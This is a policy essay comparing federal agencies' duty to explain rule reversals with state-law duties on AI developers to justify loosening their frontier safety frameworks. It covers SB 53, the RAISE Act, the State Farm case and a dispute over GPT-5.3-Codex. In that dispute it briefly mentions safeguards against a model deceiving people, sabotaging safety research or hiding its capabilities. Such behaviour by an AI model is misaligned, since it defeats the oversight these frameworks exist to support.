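# Making AI Developers Explain Weakened Safety Commitments: Lessons from Administrative Law

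## How agencies change rules and how AI developers change safety frameworks

An explanation duty requires anyone who changes a rule or commitment to give reasons that others can test. Federal agencies in the United States have this duty. An agency that wants to withdraw a regulation must publish its reasons, and people harmed by the withdrawal can ask a court whether those reasons are adequate.

AI developers can change their safety frameworks more freely than agencies can change rules. Many of the companies that build the most capable models have published these frameworks, which are policies on how they assess and limit catastrophic risks from their models, and they can mostly rewrite them when they choose. California and New York now require them to publish a justification for some changes. A fuller duty, closer to the one agencies have, might make developers produce evidence when they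 loosen a framework, either by allowing something it forbade or by dropping something it required. Whether that would work depends partly on how similar the developers' situation is to the agencies'.

### How an agency makes a rule and takes it back

Congress leaves many of the details of federal law to agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Education. Since 1946 the Administrative Procedure Act (APA) has governed how agencies set those details. Its definition of a rule covers most agency statements that implement, interpret or prescribe law or policy for the future (National Archives, *Administrative Procedure Act*). The rules that matter most here are legislative rules, which have the force of law. They can bind the agency as well as the people it regulates (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021, *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules*).

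Agencies usually make such rules through notice and comment, a process outlined in *A Brief Overview of Rulemaking and Judicial Review* (Garvey, 2017). The agency publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and names the legal authority it relies on. Anyone interested may then submit written data, views or arguments. Congress set no minimum comment period, though a 1993 presidential order calls for at least 60 days in most cases. The agency must respond only to significant comments, roughly those that would require it to change the proposal if it accepted them. It then publishes the final rule with a statement of the rule's basis and purpose, and normally waits at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. The APA calls for a "concise" statement, but in practice these statements tend to be long. An agency can skip notice and comment if it has "good cause",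 but courts are reluctant to accept that justification.

Rescission, the formal withdrawal of an issued rule, generally follows the same process, because Congress defined rule making to include "amending, or repealing a rule." Bowers and Sheffner add that courts generally treat the suspension of an existing rule as an amendment, and that they examine a rescission with the same scrutiny as a new rule. Loosening a rule can be slightly faster, because the 30-day wait does not apply to a rule that relieves a restriction. A repeal can apparently take effect on the day the agency publishes it.

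### What a court can do about it

According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), anyone who challenges a rule in court needs a concrete injury that traces back to the agency's action and that a favorable ruling would probably fix. A citizen's general interest in good government doesn't count, so people who sue on the public's behalf often fail to meet this requirement. The default deadline for suing is six years from the injury, but some statutes set much shorter ones, including some of 60 days.

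A challenger who clears those hurdles can argue that the agency acted arbitrarily. Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, a court decides whether the action was reasonable and reasonably explained. The judge isn't supposed to consider whether she would have chosen the same policy. She reviews the record, meaning the evidence and documents the agency had when it decided, and the reasons the agency gave at the time. The agency's lawyers can't save the decision by offering a better reason later. The main Supreme Court cases on how much an agency must explain when it reverses itself are *State Farm* (1983) and *FCC v. Fox* (2009).

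An agency that loses under the APA pays no money damages, but the court can vacate its rule, remand it, or both. Vacatur cancels the agency's action, so the agency can no longer enforce it against anyone. If the canceled action was a rescission, the old rule ordinarily comes back. Remand sends the matter back to the agency to explain or decide again. A court may also remand and leave the rule in force in the meantime. Lower courts accept this practice in limited circumstances, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on it, but vacatur is the ordinary result. The Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) estimates that federal courts have vacated probably tens of thousands of agency actions since 1946.

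Courts ordinarily strike down an unlawful rule for everyone, but that may change. Reuters' *At the Supreme Court, Trump aims to cut the power of judges again* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has asked the justices to narrow what judges can do under the Administrative Procedure Act. The case began when Texas medical providers and others challenged a rule on surprise medical bills, and a federal appeals court struck down parts of it nationwide. Raw Story's *Trump's new Supreme Court bid could keep unlawful rules in force* (2026) reports that the Justice Department thinks a judge should block a rule only for the people or groups who sued. Everyone else could remain subject to the rule during the litigation, possibly for years.

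That position can leave people who benefit from regulation without a useful remedy. Suppose fishermen sue because a wastewater rule is too permissive. The agency doesn't regulate the fishermen, so blocking the rule only as applied to them wouldn't help them. For this reason, Justice Brett Kavanaugh has argued that courts must keep the power to vacate a rule outright. The problem matters when applying this body of law to AI because nearly everyone a safety framework is meant to protect is, like the fishermen, exposed to the risk but not bound by the rules.

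### What a safety framework contains

METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and the first company adopted one that September. Sixteen companies agreed to publish frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve had published them, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, according to that month's version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024).

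Most of these documents center on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the developer says it will need stronger protection. The most common thresholds concern help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research. The developer runs evaluations to check whether a model is near a threshold. If it is, the framework calls for safeguards. Some protect the model's weights (the files of numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and others, such as filters and usage monitoring, make misuse harder once the public has access. Many frameworks also set conditions for halting a model's deployment or development. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight.

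People in the field call the resulting promises "if-then" commitments. For example, under Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, if a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry, then OpenAI does not deploy it until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model reaches that threshold if it could give a novice, someone with only basic relevant training, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.

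*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter version of the same idea, with a measurable key risk indicator as a proxy for how dangerous the model is and a measurable key control indicator as a proxy for how well the safeguards work. Once the risk indicator passes a set level, the control indicator must reach a set level too. If it can't, the developer pauses. The developer should also be able to show, using a risk model of how the harm would come about, why that pairing keeps the remaining risk within what it has said it will accept.

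Laying a commitment out like this makes it easier to see how a company might loosen it. The company could raise the threshold, switch to a test that fewer models trigger, accept weaker safeguards, or delete the promise to wait. If the commitment depends on a word like "sufficiently," the company can also loosen it without editing the text, by changing what it counts as sufficient.

The company that wrote a framework may change it, and all twelve frameworks provide for their own revision. In the log it keeps for its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) calls the policy "a living document" and tells readers to expect further changes. Other bodies can have a role. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, part of the company's governance structure, has been able to request outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers, but these powers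 do not give the Trust control of the policy's wording.

### Correction or retreat

Some of this rewriting is healthy. Developers wrote their frameworks for capabilities that did not yet exist, so they were unlikely to get every threshold and test right. A developer that learns its evaluation measures the wrong thing ought to replace it. But developers are also racing their rivals, and a commitment that delays a release costs them money. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a developer is correcting a mistake or weakening a commitment to stay competitive.

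Anthropic's log contains a small example. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. It then lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that this would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. That may well be right, but a company that simply found the testing burdensome could give the same reason, and a reader of the log cannot tell the difference. Anthropic does at least publish old versions of its framework and, for many updates, a marked-up comparison. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers' commitments had weakened over time without clear justification, and warn that without change logs and reasons, observers cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening.

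Vague drafting makes the problem worse, because it is hard to show that a company has weakened a commitment that was never clear. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the research group SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework scored 34 percent, and the median was 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Many frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and leave unclear who has the final say. Several measure risk relative to competitors, so standards could fall across the industry without any company clearly breaking its commitments. The scores grade documents against a demanding ideal, and a company may behave better or worse than its document suggests, but outsiders judging a revision have little else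 to go on.

### Where the two settings differ

The APA does not cover changes to AI developers' safety frameworks. It applies to an "agency," which Congress defined as an authority of the United States government, so a drafter who wants a similar duty for developers has to base it on something other than the APA. The table sets out the main differences.

| | Federal agency rule | AI developer's safety framework |
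|---|---|---|
| Source of authority | Power that Congress delegated by statute | The company's own decision, though some laws now require a framework |
| Who may sue | Anyone with a concrete injury that the agency's action caused | Nobody under the APA; public authorities where a statute provides for penalties |
| What a breach costs | No damages, but a court can vacate the action or remand it | Reputation; in California, also a fine of up to $1 million per violation |
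| How fast the subject changes | Varies by field; the comment period and waiting period alone often take 90 days | Very fast; Anthropic issued four versions of its policy within 91 days in 2026 |

The first row is incomplete, because agencies also issue general statements of policy, which tell the public how they intend to use their discretion and do not have the force of law. Garvey notes that an agency can drop one of these immediately, without asking for comments. A purely voluntary safety framework looks more like a statement of policy than a legislative rule. Requiring notice and comment for changes to such a framework would therefore hold a company to a stricter procedure than the government follows for its own policy statements. The subject matter of the company's promises may justify this, but anyone proposing the requirement would need to explain why.

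The California fine is also narrower than it looks. Stelling and colleagues describe it as a penalty for violating the developer's own framework, and add that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. A developer that rewrites the framework before acting has not violated the new text. It can then be at fault only for failing to give the public the explanation it owed for the rewrite, so the content of that explanation matters a great deal.

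The most serious practical objection to copying the agencies is probably that their procedures are slow. Anthropic published four versions of its safety framework between February 24 and May 26, 2026, including a comprehensive rewrite and an update that the company described as clarification with no significant change of substance. Ninety days of procedure might have been reasonable for the rewrite, but it would have been absurd for the clarification.

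Anyone who drafts an explanation duty for developers, or has to judge an explanation under one, will need answers to these questions, more or less in this order:

1. Which changes trigger the duty, and how much do existing laws already require?
2. What must the explanation contain when a developer reverses an earlier commitment?
3. Does a loosening need a stronger justification than the original commitment did?
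4. What does the developer owe to people who relied on the old text?
5. How can anyone check that the stated reasons are the real ones, and that the developer held them at the time?
6. Who gets to comment before the change takes effect, and which comments must the developer answer?
7. Who reviews the explanation, and what can the reviewer do about a bad one?
8. How does the duty deal with a developer that loosens a commitment without announcing a change at all?
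9. How much have duties like this prevented when agencies were the ones bound by them, and what wording would give a private company's version a chance of doing as well?

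## What AI developers must already explain when they revise a framework

Since January 2026, California has required large AI developers to explain material changes to their safety frameworks. New York has copied the requirement into a law that takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Illinois has also copied it, with the duty starting in 2028. In almost the same words, all three states require a developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new version "and a justification for that modification within 30 days." Legislators did not specify what a justification must contain.

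### The California rule

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies its revision duty only to "large frontier developers." According to *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a comparison of the two states' laws by the law firm Morrison Foerster, these are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

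Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, each of these companies must write a framework, publish it and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, among them capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the company's internal use of its own models. The company must also describe how it updates the framework, "including any criteria that trigger updates." A company could use this description to bind itself, for instance by writing that it will raise a threshold only after a specified kind of test result. But nothing in the section prevents it from writing instead that it makes updates as appropriate.

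A company can explain a change after it has already acted on it. It could weaken a safeguard on Monday, release a model under the weaker safeguard on Tuesday, and publish its reasons four weeks later. By the time of the release, it would have to publish a transparency report summarizing its risk assessments and the steps it took to follow its framework, so a careful reader might notice that something was missing. It's hard to guess whether a court would let a company rely on a framework it hasn't published yet. The section requires a company to publish the same framework it complies with, which supports an argument that it can't, but the 30-day allowance weakens that argument.

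California also lets the company redact parts of its justification when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The company must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and it must keep the full version for five years. An investigator could therefore read the full justification during that time, but the redactions could hide the evidence for weakening a commitment from the public.

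A developer may not make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk, and a large developer may not make one about whether it is following its framework. A company that defends a weaker safeguard by writing that its tests showed no added risk, when they showed the opposite, would seem to plainly violate this rule. If the test results are real but the company made the change because a rival was about to launch a product, it is much less clear whether leaving out that motive makes the explanation misleading.

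There is an exception for a statement that the company made in good faith and that was also reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere but careless explanation shouldn't qualify. As the section is worded, the exception covers only statements, so a company that fails to do what its framework requires can't defend itself by showing that it meant well.

California's attorney general enforces these requirements. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company just big enough to qualify as a large frontier developer, and a far smaller share for the biggest developers.

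### New York adds an office and Illinois adds an auditor

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's final version on March 27, 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's rules on justifications, redactions and misleading statements almost word for word. The two states require nearly identical frameworks, and Morrison Foerster describes them as identical. However, California requires a company to describe how it "approaches" each subject, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The extra detail could make a later weakening easier to spot.

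New York's attorney general can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, but private citizens can't sue. Failing to publish "a compliant document" is one ground for a penalty, and the attorney general could argue that an empty justification doesn't comply.

The bigger difference is that New York is setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to run the law. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the office can issue regulations, including "additional reporting or publication requirements." It could presumably use that power to define a material modification or list what a justification must contain. It is less certain whether it could penalize a company for giving a poor reason. Davis Polk, another law firm, notes that the office's regulations are subject to notice and comment, so the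 office would have to seek public comment before setting rules for how companies explain their changes. Companies could still change their frameworks without seeking comment.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed a third version on July 6, 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) highlight its yearly independent audit, which neither of the other states requires. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make the fee depend on the findings. The auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the act. It then reports whether the developer "substantially complied" and explains any material deviation. The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

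The audit covers the whole section of the act that contains the revision duty, so an independent auditor will at least check that a justification exists and will be able to read the redacted parts. But the Illinois legislature gave auditors no criteria for judging a justification. An auditor who finds a company's reason weak may still have to report that the company complied.

### The European version

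The European Union's AI Act puts obligations on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk." Stelling and colleagues explain that a company can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires it to supply a framework to the EU's AI Office. Under the code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories that update their framework must include a changelog that describes how and why it changed, with a version number and a date.

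That wording has two advantages over the American one. The measure applies to every update, so a company can't decide that a change was too small to explain. The company must also give the "why" along with the "how," which is some indication of what an explanation should contain. But the public may see less than the regulator does. OpenAI, for example, publishes what it calls a summary of the framework it maintains under the code.

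### What the American laws leave out

The gaps are easier to see next to what a federal agency must do when it withdraws a rule.

| | Federal agency withdrawing a rule | Developer changing a framework under the three state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Which changes count | Any amendment or repeal of a legislative rule | "Material" modifications, with no definition of the term |
| Warning beforehand | The agency normally publishes a proposal first | None |
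| Public comment | Anyone may comment, and the agency must answer significant comments | None |
| What the reasons must show | That the decision was reasonable, on the evidence the agency had at the time | No standard |
| Who tests the reasons | A court, if someone with a concrete injury sues | The attorney general may sue; in Illinois an auditor also checks compliance |

Because "material" is undefined, the company is the first to decide whether it must justify a change. If it concludes that the change is minor, it publishes no justification, and outsiders may not learn that there was anything to justify. The attorney general could later disagree, but only after noticing the change.

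The lack of a standard is probably worse. A company could double the score at which a biological-weapons test triggers stronger safeguards and explain, "We updated the threshold to reflect our current understanding of the risk." That is a reason of sorts, and it isn't false, but it contains nothing that a biologist, a judge or a competitor could check. To challenge it as inadequate, an attorney general would have to persuade a court that "justification" means more than the legislature wrote down. And nobody in California or New York has the job of reading the explanation and replying to it, so an inadequate one could stay on a website for years without consequence.

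### Federal attempts to displace the state laws

These duties may not last. In November 2025 President Trump called for one federal AI standard in place of fifty state ones, and the next month he signed an executive order to that end. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), the order gave several agencies tasks to finish by March 11. Only the Justice Department met the deadline. On January 9 it created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

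Representatives Obernolte and Trahan have drafted a bill called the Great American AI Act. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers it the best federal framework for frontier AI safety proposed so far, but thinks it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so much state law.

None of this had changed the California or New York duty by July 2026. An executive order can't repeal a state statute on its own, and the bill was still a proposal. Illinois went ahead despite the administration's opposition.

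According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI proposed in June 2026 that federal law codify the state laws, including all three discussed here. If Congress copied the revision duty as it stands, companies across the country would have to give a justification, but it would still be unclear what counts as one.

### Revisions that came without reasons

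Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, so the old and new texts could be compared line by line. Both revisions came before SB 53 took effect, when no law required the companies to explain the changes.

In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, committed to having outside experts try to break its safeguards. In the August version of its framework, xAI dropped that commitment and said only that it "may" give vetted outside testers and government agencies unredacted copies of its publications. It also replaced its plan to notify law enforcement "immediately" in certain emergencies with a statement that it "may notify" them.

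Google DeepMind made several changes between versions 2.0 and 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. Version 2.0 included a threshold for AI that substantially speeds up AI research, "e.g. 2x" compared with the rates of 2020–2024. Version 3.0 drops the number and replaces the dates with "historical rates." The company had promised to update its safety case (the structured argument that a model is safe enough) through adversarial testing and revised threat models. Now it may update the case "if deemed necessary." It replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function." It also allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to deploy it.

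Neither company published a changelog or a rationale with these changes. Some of the changes may have been corrections. For example, DeepMind may have been right to drop a number like "2x" because it was a poor measure, but it could easily have said so in a sentence. In February 2026, Anthropic did publish extensive reasoning when it removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, and Stelling and colleagues cite this as evidence that companies can explain themselves if they choose to.

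SB 53 would surely have required xAI to explain its retreat from outside testing, which is a "material" change on any reasonable reading of the word. It is less clear that DeepMind would have had to explain removing the names of its councils. The removal makes it harder to find out who approved a decision, but it doesn't weaken any safeguard, so a company's lawyers could reasonably argue that it isn't material.

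Some frameworks can also get weaker without being edited. DeepMind measures certain dangerous capabilities against "widely available" models, and Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. When a rival releases a dangerous model, both companies' commitments become weaker. Because the text stays the same, this doesn't count as a modification, and neither company has to justify it.

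OpenAI has a more careful clause for this situation. Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, lets it relax its safeguards if a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. But OpenAI must first confirm that the rival has done so, judge that relaxing would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI imposed this small duty to explain on itself, and it goes further than SB 53 in one respect, because it applies even when the company hasn't changed the framework's text.

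### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 was about a framework that OpenAI had not revised. Nolan (2026) covers it for Fortune in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Chief executive Sam Altman said it was the first model to reach the "High" category for cybersecurity risk under the company's Preparedness Framework. For models with that rating, the framework called for safeguards against misbehavior by the model itself, such as deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI broke its own framework, which California law prohibits large developers from doing.

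OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, whose wording it called "ambiguous." In the safety report published with the model, the company had written that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model lacked that ability. It conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and said it had relied on proxy tests and internal experts' judgment.

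Critics disputed both parts of OpenAI's explanation. Nathan Calvin, general counsel at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and wrote that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. It added that if the rule really was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

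That last complaint seems to me the strongest, and it exposes a weakness in the revision duty.

If a company narrows a commitment by announcing what the words meant all along, it can argue that it has interpreted the framework, not modified it, and that it therefore owes no justification. If OpenAI had instead edited the framework to add the words "in conjunction with long-range autonomy," it would have had to publish and justify the edit.

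OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not comment on investigations, including whether one existed. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, found the episode embarrassing because the law requires so little. He said a company can adopt whatever plan it likes, "changing it as needed, but not violating or lying about it."

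### Separate documents for the law

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and designated it as its official framework under SB 53. The Preparedness Framework continues alongside it. OpenAI (2026) describes the older document as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires. Anthropic has split its documents in a similar way. It explains in a footnote to version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it deals with SB 53's definitions in "separate compliance frameworks."

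A company may have ordinary reasons to keep a voluntary safety policy separate from the framework the law requires. For example, the states define catastrophic risk by the number of deaths and the dollar value of damage, and a company may want its own policy to use a different definition. But California's duty to justify revisions applies to the legal framework. If a company loosens its voluntary policy and leaves the legal framework unchanged, it may not have to give the public any justification.

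A company's room to weaken its safety policies without explanation depends on how much those policies overlap with its legal framework. OpenAI's legal framework has a biological-weapons tier that closely matches the "High" threshold in its Preparedness Framework, including the comparison with the tools of 2021, so the company would be unlikely to change one and overlook the other. In the much more general section on safeguards, OpenAI promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. A company could relax many of its practices without having to edit language this general. The ban on misleading statements offers some protection, since it covers what a company says about managing catastrophic risk in any document.

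The companies' own revision clauses differ on timing and reasons, which a drafter might find useful. OpenAI sends material updates of its legal framework to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of its Irish subsidiary "for oversight," and promises to publish the changes and justifications within 30 days. That is roughly what California already requires. Anthropic requires its board to approve any change to the Responsible Scaling Policy, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and promises to publish the new version on or before the day it takes effect, up to a month earlier than California's deadline. But Anthropic promises only to record the differences between versions, not to give reasons for them.

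The company usually gives reasons anyway, though their quality varies a lot. In May 2025 it narrowed one of its security standards to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders. It explained that the relevant biological and chemical threat came from large numbers of people gaining access to an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to happen through a technique for defeating the safeguards than through theft. It added that few employees could steal the model. This is a decent explanation because an expert could dispute each of those claims.

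In July 2026 Anthropic stopped promising to show fully unredacted risk reports to all staff with regular clearance, and promised to show them to at least 200 employees instead. Its stated reason was that some information was too sensitive to circulate so widely in a growing company. That is plausible, but Anthropic didn't explain in the entry why it chose 200. It explained even less in the entry for May 26, 2026, where it wrote that it had revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern." A reader has to compare the two versions to find out whether the threshold went up or down.

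## What an agency must say when it reverses a rule

State legislators left the word "justification" undefined, but federal judges have spent decades deciding whether agencies have explained their reversals well enough. They rely mainly on two Supreme Court decisions, one about seatbelts and one about swearing on television. In 2025 the Court added a third, about flavored e-cigarettes, on how to tell whether an agency has reversed itself at all.

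### The repeal of the passive-restraint standard

In 1966 Congress directed the Department of Transportation to set safety standards for cars, and the next year the department issued Standard 208, which required seatbelts in all cars. Too few people wore them, so the department turned to passive restraints, which protect people without any effort. These were airbags and automatic seatbelts, which attach to the door and fit themselves around the occupant. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the department's car-safety agency, estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and more than 100,000 serious injuries a year.

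By then the government had changed its mind several times. Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, counted about 60 rulemaking notices in the standard's history. One early version let carmakers instead install an ignition interlock, which kept the car from starting until the occupants buckled up. Drivers disliked it so much that Congress stopped the department from using it. In 1976 Secretary William Coleman suspended the passive-restraint requirement because he expected the public to resist it. His successor, Brock Adams, brought it back within months of taking office. Adams's version required carmakers to put either airbags or automatic belts in large cars from the 1982 model year and in all cars by 1984.

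After Ronald Reagan became president, his transportation secretary, Andrew Lewis, reopened the question in February 1981, citing the car industry's economic difficulties. NHTSA took written comments, held hearings, and in October withdrew the whole requirement. Judge Mikva noted in the appeals court's decision, *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co*, that this was ten months before the standard would have taken effect.

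NHTSA had plausible reasons for dropping the requirement. In 1977 it had expected carmakers to put airbags in 60 percent of new cars and automatic belts in the other 40 percent. By 1981 they planned to put automatic belts in about 99 percent, and owners would be able to detach nearly all of these belts and leave them detached. A detached belt protects nobody until someone reattaches it, and the requirement was meant to protect people who wouldn't make that effort. NHTSA concluded that it could not reliably predict even a 5-percentage-point increase in seatbelt use. The requirement would cost about $1 billion, and the agency feared that people who paid for a device so easy to disable would turn against safety regulation in general.

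State Farm and an association of insurers sued, and the appeals court in Washington ruled for them. In June 1983 the Supreme Court also found the withdrawal arbitrary, though for somewhat different reasons.

### Why NHTSA's explanation failed

White, writing for the Court, held that an agency that withdraws a rule owes a fuller explanation than one that never acted, because it is reversing its own earlier judgment about how best to carry out the law. He rejected the carmakers' argument that courts should review withdrawing a rule and declining to write one under the same lenient standard. The appeals court had demanded especially convincing reasons because it thought Congress had shown support for passive restraints, but White rejected that approach too and applied the ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious test.

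Under that test an agency must examine the relevant data and explain its decision, showing a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made." Judges will uphold an unclear explanation if they can reasonably make out the agency's reasoning. According to White, an agency's action is normally arbitrary if the agency did any of the following:

- It relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
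- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
- It gave an explanation that runs counter to the evidence it had.
- It gave an explanation so implausible that neither a difference of opinion nor the agency's expertise could account for it.

Three of these apply fairly easily to an AI developer. The one about improper factors is harder to apply because Congress has not told developers what they may consider when they revise a framework. A drafter would have to decide, for example, whether a developer may weaken a safeguard because a rival is about to release a model.

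NHTSA's clearest failure was to ignore an important aspect of the problem. If detachable belts don't work, the obvious response is to stop accepting them and require airbags. NHTSA still thought airbags worked, and in its October 1981 analysis it acknowledged that it had no basis for changing that view. Yet its explanation did not include a single sentence about requiring airbags alone. Its doubts about belts might have justified amending the standard, but not abolishing it.

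The lawyers who defended the withdrawal in court did offer reasons against an airbag requirement, such as the difficulty of fitting airbags in small cars and the risk of a public backlash. These may have been good reasons, but the Court would not consider them because NHTSA had not given them when it made the decision.

White wrote that an agency need not discuss every conceivable alternative, but NHTSA had to discuss airbags because they were already one of the two ways to comply with the existing standard. He also thought NHTSA could have suspended the requirement while it studied an airbag rule.

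All nine justices agreed on the airbag issue because they only had to read NHTSA's explanation to see that it didn't address airbags. They didn't have to second-guess the agency's engineering or its predictions about drivers.

The detachable belts were a harder question, and the Court split five to four on them. The best evidence came from the roughly 350,000 Rabbits that Volkswagen had already sold with detachable automatic belts. NHTSA found that belt usage in Rabbits averaged 84 percent with automatic belts and 34 percent with manual ones. The figures for General Motors' Chevettes were similar. NHTSA discounted this evidence because the buyers were somewhat atypical and because it believed that interlocks had discouraged them from detaching the belts. The Court accepted that NHTSA could do this, but it left the agency with no direct evidence that the belts would fail, only a lack of reliable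 evidence that they would succeed.

An agency may withdraw a rule because it is seriously uncertain whether the rule will work, but the majority insisted that it can't just recite the words "substantial uncertainty." It has to explain the evidence it has and, generally, why it is acting before looking for more. NHTSA had also overlooked a difference between manual and automatic belts. A driver has to fasten a manual belt on every trip, but an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it. Between 20 and 50 percent of motorists already wore seatbelts some of the time. If they reattached an automatic belt once, they might then wear it nearly always. White left it to NHTSA to decide whether this would happen, but NHTSA had to address the possibility.

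Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the four dissenters on this point, called NHTSA's explanation "by no means a model" but adequate, because the agency had acknowledged that belt use would probably rise a little and had judged that the increase wasn't worth the cost. He agreed with the majority that NHTSA hadn't adequately explained its rejection of another device, a continuous belt that occupants couldn't detach but could "spool out" to escape after a crash. NHTSA had approved this belt in 1978 but dismissed it in 1981 along with the unpopular interlock, without explaining why the public would react to the two in the same way.

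Rehnquist also wrote that NHTSA's new view seemed related to the election of a president from a different party, and he saw nothing wrong with that. Voters had chosen a new administration, and it could reasonably give more weight to cost and public resistance than the old one had, as long as it stayed within the limits Congress had set. A company's new chief executive might make the same argument for reweighing safety against speed, but her argument would be weaker because the public didn't elect her.

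### What became of the standard

The Court sent the matter back to NHTSA, which could have withdrawn the standard again if it had found better reasons. Instead, the Department of Transportation adopted a new version in 1984. According to a later Justice Department brief, it required passive restraints in all new cars, phased in over four years from September 1986. Carmakers could still choose automatic belts. The Department of Transportation promised to drop the requirement if states with two-thirds of the population passed adequate seatbelt laws by April 1989, but too few states passed laws that met its conditions.

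In 1991 Congress required airbags by statute, with a deadline of the 1998 model year for cars. That deadline was fourteen years after the date by which Adams's rule would have put some kind of passive restraint in every new car. The insurers' victory in 1983 kept the standard alive and made the department reconsider, and the department came to a different conclusion, though the victory did not itself put airbags in cars. We can't know how much of the later history would have happened without it.

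### Fleeting expletives and the test for a change of policy

Federal law bans indecent language on broadcast radio and television, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces the ban during hours when children are likely to be listening. For about 25 years, the FCC generally did not act against a broadcaster over a single swearword used for emphasis rather than literally. It dropped this exemption in 2004, after the singer Bono swore once at the Golden Globe Awards. It then applied the new policy to two awards shows that Fox had aired in 2002 and 2003, in which Cher and Nicole Richie had sworn, but it did not fine anyone.

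Courts apply the same test whether an agency makes its policy stricter, as the FCC did, or more lenient, as NHTSA did. The FCC justified its change by arguing that the distinction between literal and nonliteral swearing was artificial, because an expletive's literal meaning is what makes it offensive. It also predicted that a permanent exemption would lead to more swearing, and noted that new technology had made it easier to bleep out a single word.

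A federal appeals court in New York found the FCC's explanation inadequate. Under that court's precedents, an agency had to show why its original reasons for the old policy were no longer decisive, and why the new policy served the statute at least as well as the old one. The court also objected that the FCC had no evidence that a fleeting expletive is harmful.

The Supreme Court reversed in 2009, by five votes to four. Justice Scalia (2009), in *FCC v. Fox Television Stations, Inc*, found nothing in the APA that requires courts to review every change of policy more strictly than a new policy. (Whether they ought to is a separate argument, which a later section takes up.) He set out what an agency does have to show:

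1. It is aware that it is changing its position. It may not depart from a policy silently or disregard rules that are still on the books.
2. The statute permits the new policy.
3. There are good reasons for the new policy.
4. The agency believes that the new policy is better.

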